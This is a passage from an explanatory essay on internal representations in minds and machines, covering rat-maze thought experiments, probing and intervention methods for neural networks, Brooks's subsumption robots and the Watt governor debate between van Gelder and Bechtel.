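# Whether intelligent systems need internal representations, and how an observer can tell whether a system has one

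## What an internal representation is, and what is disputed

In cognitive science, the philosophy of mind and computer science, an internal representation is a state inside a system that stands for something, usually in the outside world, and can guide what the system does. Most researchers who study minds and brains use such states to explain perception, memory and planning. Computer scientists use the same word, often more loosely, for the patterns of numbers that form inside trained neural networks. A minority of philosophers, psychologists and neuroscientists think that much intelligent behaviour involves no representations.

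Suppose a rat enters a cross-shaped maze from the south every day for a week, turns left, and finds cheese at the western end. One night an experimenter moves the cheese to the eastern end and seals both ends so that no smell escapes. The next morning the rat still goes west.

After the cheese is moved, several things about the rat still correlate with where the cheese used to be. The whiskers on one side may have worn down against the wall of the western arm, and an observer who knew the maze could work out from the wear which way the rat had been going. But the wear doesn't affect which arm the rat chooses, and it doesn't become mistaken when the cheese moves. A memory of the cheese's location would lead the rat to choose the western arm, and would be mistaken once the cheese had moved.

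The wear and the memory are both internal states, conditions inside a system that can vary and be measured, whether or not they represent anything. Only the memory is a candidate for a representation. Its content, meaning what it is about and can therefore get wrong, is that the cheese is in the west. An internal state that represents something false, as this one does, is a misrepresentation.

The run west does not prove that the rat has such a memory, because it may only have a habit of turning left. The experimenter could check by starting the rat from the north, where a left turn leads east and a rat that remembers the place will turn right. Even a right turn would not be conclusive, since a lamp at the western end might attract the rat. More generally, different internal mechanisms can produce the same behaviour, and even the same policy, which is the rule that takes an agent from its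 situation, history and goal to an action. Yetman (2025) points out in *Representation in large language models* that a look-up table, which lists an output for each input, can reproduce any finite function that a system computes with representations. A table has no output for an input missing from its list, so behaviour in unfamiliar situations is better evidence of representations than behaviour in practised ones.

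If the rat knows more than one location, people may say it has a world model. The term covers internal information about what an environment is like, such as the layout of the arms, and about how it changes, such as where a right turn will lead. A system could have information about the layout but be unable to use it to predict anything.

### Standing in for what is absent

In the essay *Representational Genera*, quoted in the Brains Blog discussion *representing plants* (2017), the philosopher John Haugeland observes that plants which follow the sun with their leaves need not represent it, because the sun itself guides the movement. When the relevant features are not always present, something else can stand in for them, "with the power to guide behavior in ...". The stand-in is the representation, and its content is whatever it stands in for.

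By this criterion, a rat that follows a scent to the cheese needs no representation of the cheese, and a rat that remembers a sealed-off location has one. The criterion also raises doubt about whether many controllers, systems that act on their surroundings to keep some quantity within bounds, have representations. A thermostat's sensor responds continuously to the room's temperature, so it is unclear what a stand-in would add. Clark and Toribio (1994), in *Doing without representing?*, used a similar idea to challenge anti-representational theories. They called a problem "representation-hungry" if solving it requires sensitivity to things that are distant, non-existent or highly abstract, where the surroundings do not supply enough information to guide behaviour.

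When a system acts on something it cannot currently sense, an internal stand-in for that thing is a good hypothesis, but the behavior does not prove there is one. A rat can reach cheese it cannot see from a junction just by habitually turning left there. The habit could itself be called a stand-in, but then every learned tendency would represent whatever it was useful for, and the word "representation" would no longer distinguish remembering where the cheese is from merely turning left.

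### Explicit, distributed and structural

People who ask whether a system represents something may mean different things. Some want an explicit representation, one whose content a user can read off with little further computation, such as a stored symbol or a single dedicated unit. Others would accept a distributed representation, in which a pattern over many units carries the content, and each unit takes part in many such patterns. Still others want structural resemblance, meaning that relations among the internal states match relations among the things represented, as distances on a map match distances in a city.

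A hypothetical robot shows that being explicit, being distributed and having structural resemblance are different properties of a representation. The robot has to remember which of sixteen cups in a row holds food. Its designer could install sixteen units, one for each cup, and switch on only the unit for the cup with food. This representation is as explicit as possible, but it has no structural resemblance to the row, because the pattern for the first cup differs from the pattern for its neighbour exactly as much as from the pattern for the last cup. The designer could instead use a hundred units and give each cup a random pattern of on and off, which would make the representation distributed but still give it no resemblance to the row. A third option is a single unit whose output rises in equal steps from the first cup to the last. This representation isn't distributed, but it preserves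 the order and spacing of the cups.

All three robots find the food, but they would make different mistakes. A little noise in the single graded unit sends that robot to a neighbouring cup, while an error that turns one random pattern into another could send the robot that uses those patterns anywhere along the row. An observer can therefore learn something about the format from the mistakes. An observer who searched the hundred-unit robot for a dedicated "cup nine" unit would find none, but would be wrong to conclude that the robot did not represent cup nine.

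A representation can be both distributed and explicit. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) report in *Use and usability* that neuroscientists often call information explicit if one plausible further stage of neural processing can extract it, and that a weighted sum over many cells counts as such a stage. An object's identity is present in the retina's output but is not explicit there, because the brain has to do a lot of further processing before that identity is easy to extract.

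### Looking inside a network

An artificial neural network consists of many simple units joined by weighted connections. Each unit combines the numbers it receives into one number, its activation for the given input, and passes it on. Training adjusts the weights until the network's outputs are good enough. Nobody writes representations into the network, so researchers have to find out after training whether it has any.

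One basic quantity in that search is mutual information, which measures in bits how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. Yetman gives the standard definition:

I(X, Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

H(X) is the entropy of X, the average surprise at learning its value, and H(X|Y) is the average surprise that remains once Y is known. If the cheese is equally likely to be east or west, its location has an entropy of one bit. An internal state that always matches the location leaves no uncertainty, so it carries one bit of information about it. A state that matches nine times in ten carries about 0.53 bits, and an unrelated state carries none. The measure is symmetrical, so fire carries as much information about smoke as smoke does about fire. Representation is not symmetrical, since the rat's memory is about the cheese without the cheese being about the memory.

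A probe is a small model that researchers train to predict some fact from a network's activations. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, notes that training a probe amounts to estimating the mutual information between the activations and the fact, and that the score depends on the network, the choice of probe and the data used to train it. A probe may therefore fail because it was the wrong one to use, and even when it succeeds, the network may not use the information. To test whether it does, researchers use an intervention, which is a deliberate change to an internal state, and observe the effect on behaviour. With the cup robot, they could overwrite the pattern for cup three with the pattern for cup nine and watch where the robot goes.

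### Carrying information, being usable, being used

Baker and colleagues sort the ways philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists use "representation" into three levels. At Level 1, any internal state that carries information about something represents it, provided the statistical dependence between them is not spurious. By this standard, heart rate represents excitement, and the rat's worn whiskers represent the old location of the cheese. This undemanding notion lets computer scientists study the mathematical properties of a network's inner layers without first arguing about whether those layers "really" represent, and it gives experimenters something to look for in data. But it does not settle what a state is about. A cell in the visual cortex that responds to a bright patch beside a dark one carries information about an edge in the image, a boundary between two objects and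 an element of some texture, so at Level 1 it plausibly represents all three.

Level 1 also leaves no room for misrepresentation. Baker and colleagues imagine someone wearing prism glasses that swap left and right, who reaches left for an object on the right. Because the swap is consistent, the person's internal state depends on the object's position as tightly as before, even though the visual system seems to misrepresent where the object is. The same is true in the maze. A state that always sends the rat the wrong way, west when the cheese is east and east when it is west, carries one full bit about the cheese, as much as a state that is always right. Mutual information measures how reliably two things vary together, so it doesn't depend on which value ought to go with which.

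Redescribing what a state represents can also make an apparent error disappear. People often see faces in electrical outlets. If a face-sensitive area of the brain responds the same way to faces and to outlets that resemble them, then at Level 1 it correctly represents "a face or a face-like outlet". Likewise, the rat's memory becomes an accurate record of where the cheese was last week. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, describe a stricter notion of information from the philosopher Fred Dretske, on which a state can carry the information that something is so only if it is so. If representing were simply carrying information in that sense, nothing could represent falsely.

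Level 2 adds the requirement that the information be potentially useful, meaning that it is relevant to the system's goals, is in a format the system could use, or both. Information can meet one condition without the other. Details of wall texture may be easy to decode from a rat's brain but useless for finding cheese, though they could become useful if the rat had to climb out of the maze. Considering the task makes it possible to identify misrepresentation. If the face-sensitive area's job is to help identify other people, its response to an outlet is a mistake. Level 2 also allows for states about things that aren't present, such as brain activity that seems to trace a route the animal has never taken through a maze.

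Most probing studies are at Level 2 and share its weaknesses. The experimenter decides what counts as the task and which decoder fairly models what the system could read, and Level 2 offers no way to settle disagreements about either. The choice of decoder matters because it affects what information can be found, just as an encrypted file can be read only with the key. Worse, information can be relevant to the task and easy to decode but have no effect on the system's behaviour.

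At Level 3, a state counts as a representation only if the system uses it, and the evidence comes mainly from interventions. Neuroscientists think an area of the monkey's visual cortex represents motion partly because interfering with it changes the monkey's judgements about which way a field of dots is moving. In people, electrically stimulating the face-sensitive area produces face-like experiences, and damage to it impairs face recognition specifically. An error at this level is an event with an internal cause, as when a robot hand closes on empty air because an internal state had the effect that a real object would have had.

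Testing whether a system uses a state also has limits. In brains, it is hard to alter one state without changing anything else. Showing that a state affects behaviour doesn't settle what the state represents. Researchers have known for decades which part of a frog's brain drives its strikes at prey, but they still argue about whether the state there means "food" or "small moving thing". Such tests also miss states that are not yet in use, such as a foreign phrase that someone has memorised without understanding, which may matter a great deal later. Baker and colleagues insist that the levels serve different research projects and that a higher level is not a better one. That seems right about research in general, but saying that a system acts as it does because of what it represents is a Level 3 claim, which decoding alone cannot support.

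Philosophers who want a stricter definition disagree about whether a representation must be capable of being wrong. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, requires that a pattern of activations carry information about a property, that the system use this information for a task, and that the pattern could at least in principle misrepresent the property. Yetman proposes that a state is a representation if it carries information about a feature, the system can exploit that information, doing so enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state plays a causal role in the mechanism behind that behaviour. Yetman does not require that the state could misrepresent the feature, arguing that accuracy by itself explains neither success nor failure. A driver who keeps to the highways does well with a map of Toronto that gets all the other streets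 wrong, and someone who holds a perfect map upside down reliably gets lost. This argument counts against explaining failure by error alone, but it does less to show that a state that could not be wrong would still be about anything.

### The main positions

Realists hold that representations are as real as any other part of a system's mechanism. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) similarly describes them as internal components whose function is to encode information about external things and so drive appropriate behaviour.

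Others regard talk of representations as a useful way of describing a system. Egan, in *How to think about mental content*, distinguishes the vehicle, a physical state with causal powers, from its content. Someone who holds this kind of view can accept that the vehicle is real but treat the content as part of a scientist's explanation. In the strongest versions, representation is observer-relative, meaning that it depends on how someone chooses to describe the system and not on the system alone. Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance" is the best-known related idea.

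A third camp denies that basic cognition involves representations. Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin argue that basic minds have no content, and Anthony Chemero explains cognition through the continuous interaction of body and surroundings. Rodney Brooks had earlier built robots designed to work without a central model. In *Tolerant Enactivist Cognitive Science*, Raleigh distinguishes the modest claim that psychological explanations need not ascribe content to internal processes from the strong claim that ascribing it is a confusion. The neuroscientist John Krakauer accepts that humans have representational capacities but holds that most intelligent behaviour does not use them.

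Experiments can challenge some of these positions more than others. If changing one internal state reliably redirected the rat to another arm, a theorist who denied that the rat had any stand-in for the cheese would have to explain the result, while someone who treats content as a useful description could easily accept it. Baker and colleagues suspect that the question of which states are really representations no longer matters much once there are several legitimate notions of representation, although one can still ask whether a brain has the structure that a given theory attributes to it.

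### How researchers use the word

Favela and Machery (2023), in *Investigating the concept of representation in the neural and psychological sciences*, tested how firmly scientists grasp the concept. They analysed answers from 177 neuroscientists, 159 psychologists and 184 philosophers, out of the 736 people who completed their survey. Each participant read short accounts of experiments in which part of a brain responded to pictures, mostly of faces. They then rated six descriptions of that response on a seven-point scale from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree". Three descriptions implied that the activity was about something (it "represents", "is about" or "identifies" the stimulus). Two were plainly causal ("responds to", "processes"), and the last was "carries information about".

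The survey had four studies. One varied whether a single neuron or a whole area responded, another varied whether the area responded only to faces or also to houses, and a third varied whether participants learned that the area fed into a wider network. In the fourth, an area that normally responds to faces responded once to a house.

When asked directly whether cognition involves representations, an overwhelming majority in each discipline said yes. When asked about particular cases, the neuroscientists and psychologists accepted the causal and informational descriptions, but their average answer on "represents" was "neither agree nor disagree". Their answers clustered around the middle rather than splitting into two camps. Whether the response came from a neuron or an area made very little difference. Embedding the area in a network had no detectable effect on "represents", and responding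 to faces alone made a clear difference only to the psychologists. The scientists were also unwilling to call the response to the house a misrepresentation, although philosophers commonly hold that a representation must be capable of error.

Favela and Machery infer that the concept is imprecise and that scientists should reform it or drop it. Richmond (2023), in a published commentary on the survey, replies that a concept can be useful without sorting things into those that fall under it and those that don't. Engineers, for example, can model traffic with fluid mechanics without deciding whether traffic is a fluid. The survey's brief descriptions may also have made respondents hesitate. The faces were in plain view, so by Haugeland's criterion nothing needed to stand in for them, and no intervention showed that the activity affected anyone's behavior. A scientist who cared about either point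 had good reason to choose the middle of the scale. The single response to a house could also have been noise.

At a computational neuroscience conference in 2024, Baker and colleagues informally polled visitors to their poster, asking them to mark the level at which they think about representations and the level at which they publish. Some reported thinking at Level 3 and publishing at Level 2, or thinking at Level 2 and publishing at Level 1. Nobody reported publishing at a higher level than the one at which they think.

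## Brooks's mobile robots, built to work without a central model

In 1984 the roboticist Rodney Brooks began building mobile robots at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in reaction to the designs researchers had used since the late 1960s. As Brooks recounts in *Intelligence Without Reason* (1991), the best-known earlier machines were Shakey at the Californian institute SRI, the Cart at Stanford, and Hilare in Toulouse. All three sensed their surroundings, built a two- or three-dimensional model, planned a path through it and then moved. Most of the computing went into perception and model-building, and the robots were extremely slow even in rooms their makers had simplified for them. The Cart failed when the sun moved, because the moving shadows caused errors in its estimate of its position.

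The world models described the layout of the robot's surroundings, and the planner worked from that description alone. If someone moved a chair after the robot had finished sensing, the plan would be based on an out-of-date layout. Brooks instead had the robot keep consulting its sensors, using the world "as its own best model".

### Avoiding, wandering, exploring

Brooks called the design the subsumption architecture. The control system consists of layers that each connect sensors to motors and produce a complete piece of behaviour. The builder gets the lowest layer working on a real robot before adding the next. Each layer contains finite-state machines, simple devices that switch between a few internal conditions depending on their inputs and send each other small numbers along fixed wires. The first robot, Allen, had sonar sensors and three layers. Its design fits the principle in *Intelligence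 Without Representation* (Brooks, 1991) that builders should divide a system into parallel producers of activity rather than information-processing units that pass representations to one another.

Allen's lowest layer keeps the robot from hitting things. The sonar sensors report the distance to the nearest surface in each direction. One machine checks whether anything is directly ahead and, if so, sends a halt signal to the machine that drives the robot forward. Another treats each echo as a push away from the surface that returned it, and adds up the pushes. The strength of each push is inversely proportional to the square of the distance. A wall two metres to the left contributes a push of 1/2² = 0.25 to the right, and a person half a metre in front contributes a push of 1/0.5² = 4 backwards. If the total passes a threshold, the robot turns in the direction of the combined push and drives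 that way. With only this layer running, Allen would sit in the middle of an empty room until somebody walked up to it, and then retreat.

The second layer makes the robot wander. Every ten seconds or so, it generates a random heading and adds it as a pull to the pushes from the sonar. It then sends the sum to the steering in place of the lower layer's command. In what Brooks calls suppression, a message from the higher layer replaces the lower layer's messages on a wire for a short, fixed time. A higher layer can also inhibit a lower one, which blocks a message without replacing it. Because the sum includes the pushes from the sonar, the robot goes roughly where the random heading points while still steering around the furniture. The halt reflex works as before.

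The third layer explores by picking out a distant open space and sending a heading towards it, which suppresses the random heading. The lower layers often push the robot off this course without signalling the third layer, so that layer has to detect the change by measuring how far the wheels have turned, and then correct the heading.

Suppose a person steps in front of Allen while it is crossing a room towards such a place. The next sonar reading triggers the halt signal, which stops the wheels. The same reading produces a large push backwards, which combines with the exploring layer's heading to turn the robot aside. Once it has gone around the person, the measured wheel movements show that it has drifted, and the exploring layer sends a new heading. When the person leaves, the push disappears with the next reading, and the robot has no map from which the person must be deleted.

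Brooks reports that Allen outperformed the Cart on comparable tasks while using much less computation. Shakey's tasks differed in kind, so the comparison does not extend to it.

### Herbert and the soda cans

The second robot, Herbert, built by Brooks's student Jonathan Connell, took this approach further. It wandered around offices looking for soda cans, picked one up and returned with it to where the robot had started. Its designers allowed no internal state to last longer than three seconds and no communication between the modules that produced its behaviours.

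The modules coordinated through the robot's surroundings and its body. A laser-based can finder drove Herbert until its arm was lined up with a can, but sent no message to the arm. The arm's modules monitored the wheels and made the arm reach when the wheels stopped turning. The hand closed whenever something broke an infrared beam between the fingers, so a person could give Herbert a can and the arm would retract as it did when Herbert found a can itself.

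Herbert also needed no map to get home. It followed rules such as "when passing through a door southbound, turn left", with one set for going out and another for coming back. The distance between its fingers determined which set it used. When they held a can, Herbert used the homeward rules and retraced its path. Observers tended to think it was planning routes and building a map.

The evidence that Herbert's parts worked is stronger than the evidence that the whole robot did. Brooks reports tens of successful trials at finding cans, over a hundred pick-ups and many hours of navigation, but only "one finale" in which the robot did everything in sequence. The chips also worked loose from their sockets about every fifteen minutes, which limited the length of a run but had nothing to do with representation. One complete run is enough to show that a robot can do the task without a map, but not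 that animals or people do such things in the same way. Brooks acknowledges this limit, saying that neither approach to artificial intelligence can claim to be necessary, and that the most anyone can expect for now is to find one that is sufficient.

### Three claims under one title

*Intelligence Without Representation*, which Brooks finished in 1987, concludes that for very simple intelligence, explicit representations and models of the world get in the way, and it is better to use the world as its own model. It also hypothesizes that representation is the wrong "unit of abstraction" for most of an intelligent system. The hypothesis is advice to engineers about where to divide a system into parts, and someone could follow it while accepting that the parts contain representations.

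The title suggests something stronger, and readers have taken at least three different claims from it. The first is that the robots have no central model, meaning no single description of the surroundings that all the parts use. This is clearly true of Allen and Herbert. The second is that they have no explicit symbols, such as a token for "chair" that a program could combine with other tokens. This is also true of both robots, since their messages are small numbers whose meaning depends on the machines that send and receive them. The third and strongest claim is that nothing inside the robots represents anything, and Allen is a poor example of this. Its sonar readings carry information about nearby surfaces, so they qualify at Baker and colleagues' Level 1. In *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (1990), Brooks even calls the scheme of treating echoes as pushes an "internal representation". The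 exploring layer is a more serious problem for the claim, because it has to keep track of a destination while the lower layers steer the robot elsewhere.

Brooks later wrote in *Intelligence Without Reason* that it was "invalid" to read his earlier paper as advocating no representation at all. He said he had rejected explicit representations of goals and the representation schemes of traditional artificial intelligence, which required an objective inventory of the world, with one internal item for each external object, tracked over time. The robots could have "partial models of the world", in forms that suited particular tasks. This was only partly a retreat, since Brooks had already said in the earlier paper that each layer extracts only the aspects of the world that are relevant to it.

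### Toto's map

Brooks's main example of a partial model is Toto, a robot that Maja Mataric built in the same laboratory. Toto wandered around offices, built a map from landmarks and used it to get from one place to another, all within a layered design.

The lowest layers made Toto follow walls and the edges of furniture. Another layer detected landmarks, such as a flat stretch of wall or a corridor, and sent a signal to the map layer once its certainty passed a fixed threshold. The map layer began as a set of identical, unassigned small networks of finite-state machines. When Toto came to a new landmark, a selection process among the free networks assigned one to it, and that network formed links to the networks for neighbouring landmarks. These networks were the nodes of the map, and they tracked Toto's position by predicting the next landmark, comparing the prediction with the detector's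 output, and using a rough compass-based estimate of position.

To send Toto somewhere, a higher layer excited the node for the destination. The excitation spread from node to node along the links, adding up the estimated length of the route. When it reached the node for Toto's present location, it indicated which direction to take. If it came from one side with a total of twelve metres and from the other with twenty, Toto took the shorter route. The excitation had already reached the node for the next landmark, so the next direction was available when Toto got there. If two destinations were active, Toto went to the nearer one.

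The nodes that made up this map also worked out the route, so no separate planner had to read it. Brooks concludes that layered systems can have predictions, plans and goals without central, manipulable or symbolic representations. He does not conclude that they can do so without any representations, and he could not, because Toto has them by almost any definition. Its nodes stand in for landmarks that its sensors cannot currently reach, and the links between them structurally resemble the layout of the building. The nodes also guide where Toto goes.

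Toto's map can also be wrong. If someone blocked a doorway after Toto had mapped it, the excitation would still pass through the corresponding link, and Toto would set out on a blocked route. Shakey's plans had the same weakness. Toto's lower layers would at least keep it from running into the obstacle.

### Who uses the representation?

Another reason Brooks doubted that the robots contained representations is that observers tend to attribute them. Someone watching Allen might say that it knows where the far corner is and has decided to go there. *Intelligence Without Representation* argues that only the observer imputes a central representation or central control, and that the robot itself is a collection of competing behaviours. People wrongly credited Herbert with a map, which its designers had deliberately not given it, but that does not mean they would be wrong to credit Toto with one.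 More recent work on controllers has put a version of the claim about observers into mathematical form.

Inman Harvey, who works on artificial evolution and robots at the University of Sussex, makes a more general argument in *Untimed and Misrepresented* (1992). He starts from the formula "P is used by Q to represent R to S", where P is the sign, R is what it stands for, and Q and S are the parties who use it, normally people who share a convention. The convention matters because signs are arbitrary. A red traffic light means stop in most places, but Harvey writes that it meant go in Mao's China. The question of what a red light represents has no answer without a community of drivers in mind. Harvey thinks that researchers who ask what a pattern inside a neural network represents are usually making the same mistake of leaving out the users.

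Harvey argues that a variable called "pop_size" in a computer program represents the size of a population to the programmer and to other people who use the program, and that programs are therefore not a counterexample. Programmers also find it convenient to imagine little clerks inside the machine, one keeping count and another looking things up, and to say that the variables represent things to these clerks. *Evolution and the Origins of the Rational* accepts this as a harmless way to explain a central heating system. But it misleads when the aim is to explain how a physical mechanism gives rise to a mind, because the clerks already have minds. Harvey compares such an explanation to the Beatrix Potter story in which lettuce makes rabbits sleepy because it is "soporific". On this view, describing a brain state as a representation puts a mental term into what should be a physical description.

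Harvey's formula still allows one part of a system to use the state of another. In the 1992 paper, he explicitly lets modules take the places of Q and S, provided that the speaker says which modules they are. He objects that someone has to choose how to divide the network, usually from many possible ways, and that this choice determines "who is representing what to whom". Internal representations therefore exist only relative to an observer's division of the system.

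How much this matters depends on the system. In Allen, a wire carries a heading from the exploring layer to the machine that combines it with the sonar pushes. If an engineer replaced the number for "north" with the number for "east", Allen would turn east. An observer who drew the boundaries differently, putting both layers inside one module, would no longer call the heading a message between modules, but it would still have the same effect. Using the number takes only a mechanism that turns the robot by that amount, so this account doesn't assume a mind inside the robot to interpret it.

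Harvey's worry has more force where a network has no clear divisions between its parts. Harvey points out that in the primate visual system, many more fibres run back from the visual cortex to the relay station below it than run from the eye to that station, so it is not obvious which part is the sender and which the receiver. Harvey therefore thinks experiments should settle, case by case, whether it is useful to talk about representation. This position is more moderate than the charge of smuggling suggests. In a later paper, *Misrepresentations* (2008), Harvey attributes much of the controversy to people using the word "representation" in incompatible senses without noticing.

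Herbert is an odd case for the formula. The can finder stops the wheels in front of a can, and the arm responds to the stillness by reaching. The stillness could be P, with the can as R and the two modules as Q and S. The formula does not require P to be inside the head, and here P is the robot's body being at rest relative to the floor. If that counts as representing, then Herbert's designers moved one representation out of the control system rather than eliminating representations.

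### A wall in front and a charger out of sight

Some tasks may still require an internal representation. Returning to a charger in another room, for example, might require one even if avoiding a wall does not.

The robot senses the wall continuously. The push grows as the robot approaches and the echoes return sooner, then fades as it turns away. If someone moves the robot next to a different wall, it avoids that one just as well. A stored record of the first wall would not help and could go out of date.

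Suppose the robot is at a junction where the charger is out of range and the corridors to the east and west look the same to its sensors. Its current readings are the same whether the charger is east or west, so a rule that depends only on those readings will send it the same way in both cases, which is wrong in one of them. To turn the right way in both, the robot needs something besides its current readings that differs between the two cases.

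That something need not be a representation inside the robot. Its owner could put a beacon on the charger, which would make the problem like that of the wall again. The robot could leave a trail on the floor. Or the designer could do what Connell did with Herbert and write rules that fit the building, so that the robot's only changing internal state is whether it is on its way out or back. Herbert returned to a starting point that was out of sight, using nothing that stood for its location. But the knowledge of the building was in Connell's choice of rules, which would have been useless in a different building.

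A more flexible robot could keep a running record of its displacement. If it leaves the charger and travels four metres east and three metres north, the record gives the charger's position as four metres west and three metres south. This works in any open space, from any position the robot reaches on its own wheels. But if someone carries the robot two metres east with its wheels off the ground, the record doesn't change, and the robot heads for a spot two metres east of the charger. An observer who takes the record to represent the charger's position can predict the size and direction of this error, and could produce the same error by changing the stored number without moving the robot.

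The charger is a small example of what Clark and Toribio call a representation-hungry problem. They object that Brooks and similar theorists have had most of their successes on problems like the wall, which are weak evidence about tasks such as planning a holiday or regretting a remark. In a 1999 passage quoted in Jordanous's *Intelligence without Representation: A Historical Perspective* (2020), Clark predicted that researchers would find "more and more evidence" of inner models as tasks became more representation-hungry. Toto fits this prediction, since the laboratory added a map when it wanted a robot that could travel to any known landmark. Researchers have now also proved that agents able to pursue a wide enough range of goals must have learned a model of their environment.

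Jan Degenaar and Erik Myin reply in *Representation-hunger reconsidered* (2014) that a thing's absence does not settle whether thinking about it requires representations. They argue that whether thinking about absent or abstract things requires representations depends on whether more basic kinds of cognition do. Someone who doubts that a creature needs internal contents to deal with the wall in front of it can say that its past encounters with the charger have changed how it tends to move, and that this change explains its behaviour without being about anything.

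Degenaar and Myin are right that the argument from the junction establishes only that something must differ between the two cases, and Herbert illustrates how small that difference can be. But the running record is more than a changed disposition. It has separate values for distance east and distance north, the steering uses both, and its errors make sense only in relation to where the charger is. Degenaar and Myin could still insist that none of this amounts to content in the philosopher's sense, but an engineer trying to find out why the robot had stopped two metres from the charger would look at the record.

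### Concepts and central control

Kirsh (1991), in *Today the earwig, tomorrow man*, objects to a different part of Brooks's case. The robots' wires carry signals that vary with edges, obstacles and the position of the hand. If such signals count as representations, Brooks already accepts that robots need them. Kirsh argues that the deeper disagreement is over concepts. A creature with the concept "red" can recognise what red apples and red paint have in common and consider whether another object might be red, even if it isn't. Kirsh presents Brooks as holding that perhaps 97% of human activity involves no such concepts.

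Kirsh concedes that people can do a jigsaw largely by looking, because the pieces and the partly finished picture guide each move. He calls such a task perceptually hard but intellectually simple. He also grants that early vision can produce explicit information about edges and depth that no one would call conceptual. But taking advice, recalling a similar case and imagining how something might turn out do rely on concepts, and Kirsh thinks people do these things constantly. Speakers also choose among dozens of words in a few hundred milliseconds, which undermines the argument that conceptual thought is too slow for ordinary action. Kirsh concludes that concepts either are necessary for some kinds of perception, learning and control or make them computationally simpler.

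Brooks responded by betting that the approach would extend to "the whole story", including human intelligence, and that thought would emerge as robots dealt with more complicated surroundings. *Intelligence Without Reason* admits that nobody could yet say whether layered designs would scale up, and adds that the same was true of symbolic ones. The robots provided little evidence that Brooks was right. Toto could find the shorter of two routes, but its design gave it no way to consider which route would be shorter if a door were closed.

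Vincent Müller, in *Is there a future for AI without representation?* (2007), argues that most of what was supposed to be new about these robots, including the absence of representation, can also be found in conventional systems. In his view, Brooks really rejected central control. Müller considers this important because people tend to picture an intelligent agent as a central processor of representations, and he thinks cognition without representation becomes a more promising idea once they drop that picture. Toto supports his point about central control better than his point about representation, because Mataric removed the central processor and found that the robot still needed a map.

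## The steam-engine governor: does the angle of its arms represent speed?

The governor that James Watt designed in the late eighteenth century keeps a steam engine running at a nearly steady speed. In *What might cognition be, if not computation?* (1995), the philosopher Tim van Gelder argued that nothing in the governor represents the speed, and that minds may work in the same way. His claim is surprising because it seems natural to suppose that some part of the governor must register the speed. The governor contains no numbers, unlike Brooks's robots, where anyone looking for representations could start with the numbers that small machines sent to one another.

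### How the governor works

An engine that drives several looms slows down when someone connects another loom and speeds up when someone disconnects one. *Homeostasis and Causal Control* (Weinberger, 2025) explains that a worker could let in more steam whenever the engine slowed and less whenever it sped up, but might react too late. Watt's governor makes the adjustment mechanically. The engine's flywheel turns a vertical spindle with two hinged arms, each with a heavy ball at its end. When the spindle turns faster, the balls swing outwards and the arms rise. A linkage joins the arms to the throttle valve, so rising arms partly close the valve and the engine slows. When the arms fall, the valve opens again.

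In 1868 the physicist Maxwell, in *On Governors*, derived a general equation for the motion of such devices. Applied to Watt's arms, with a term added for friction, it becomes the equation that the philosopher William Bechtel (2011), in *Representing Time of Day in Circadian Clocks*, discusses:

d²φ/dt² = (nω)² cos φ sin φ − (g/l) sin φ − r (dφ/dt)

Here φ is the angle between the arms and the vertical, t is time and ω is the speed of the engine. The gearing, n, is the number of spindle turns per engine turn, so nω is the speed of the spindle. The strength of gravity is g, the length of the arms is l, and r measures the friction at the hinges. The left side is the acceleration of the angle. On the right, the first term is the outward effect of the rotation, the second is the pull of gravity towards the vertical, and the third is friction, which opposes the arms' movement.

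If the engine runs at a constant speed for long enough, the arms settle. The acceleration and the friction term are then both zero, so the outward effect must equal the pull of gravity. Unless the arms are hanging straight down, both sides can be divided by sin φ, which leaves:

cos φ = g/(l n²ω²)

With arms half a metre long and a spindle turning at 5 radians per second (about 48 turns a minute), cos φ is 9.81/(0.5 × 25), or 0.785, and the arms settle at about 38 degrees. At 6 radians per second they settle at about 57 degrees, but going from 6 to 7 raises them by only about nine degrees. A cosine cannot exceed 1, so the formula has no solution when the spindle turns more slowly than √(g/l), which is about 4.4 radians per second. Below that speed the arms hang straight down, whether the engine is running slowly or has stopped.

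The formula holds only once the arms have settled. Suppose several looms stop at once and the spindle jumps from 5 to 6 radians per second before the arms have had time to move. The arms are still at 38 degrees, and the valve is still set for the old speed. According to the full equation, the arms are accelerating outwards at about 5.35 radians per second per second, but for a moment an observer who worked out the speed from the angle alone would get 5 radians per second instead of 6.

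The governor also does not hold the speed exactly constant, although textbooks often say it does. With an extra loom to drive, the engine needs more steam, so the valve has to stay wider open. For that, the arms must stay lower, which happens only if the spindle turns more slowly. If the arms settled at 50 degrees under a light load and 45 degrees under a heavy one, the spindle's speed would fall from about 5.5 to 5.3 radians per second. Maxwell grouped Watt's device with what he called moderators, which reduce changes in speed but do not eliminate them. Weinberger concludes that the governor is better understood as matching the steam supply to a varying demand.

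### Van Gelder's two governors

Van Gelder contrasted Watt's device with an imaginary computational governor that would measure the flywheel's speed and compare it with the desired speed. If the two differed, it would measure the steam pressure, calculate how much the pressure should change and how far to turn the valve, turn it, and start again. *Explaining the Behaviour of Springs, Pendulums, and Cognizers* (Wheeler, 1993), which discusses an earlier draft of van Gelder's paper, lists the parts needed, including a speed meter, a pressure gauge, two calculating devices and an executive to keep the steps in order. These parts would have to send each other figures for speed and pressure, and almost everyone would call those figures representations.

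In Watt's governor, the arms, the valve and the engine's speed all change together, with no separate steps of measuring, calculating and acting. Van Gelder called this relationship coupling, a term from dynamical systems theory, the mathematics of how systems change over time. Two systems are coupled when the state of each affects how the other is changing. The engine's speed appears in the equation for the arms, and the angle of the arms appears in the equation for the engine because it controls the valve. Van Gelder proposed that a brain is coupled to its surroundings in a similar way, and that psychologists should describe the two with equations of this kind.

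### Bechtel's reply

Van Gelder and Bechtel both take a representation to be a stand-in that guides behaviour, but they disagree about whether the arm angle stands in for the engine's speed.

Van Gelder observed that standard explanations of the governor never mention representations, and inferred that the notion does not help explain how it works. Bechtel, in *Representations and Cognitive Explanations* (1998), replied that an explanation can rely on a stand-in without calling it a representation. The governor and its engine combine three parts that work on different physical principles. Steam pressure and the load determine the speed of the flywheel, centrifugal force determines the angle of the arms, and a mechanical linkage determines the opening of the valve. The flywheel's speed cannot move the valve directly. Watt added the arms to encode the speed in a form that the linkage could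 use, which is the first thing one would point out to somebody who did not understand the machine.

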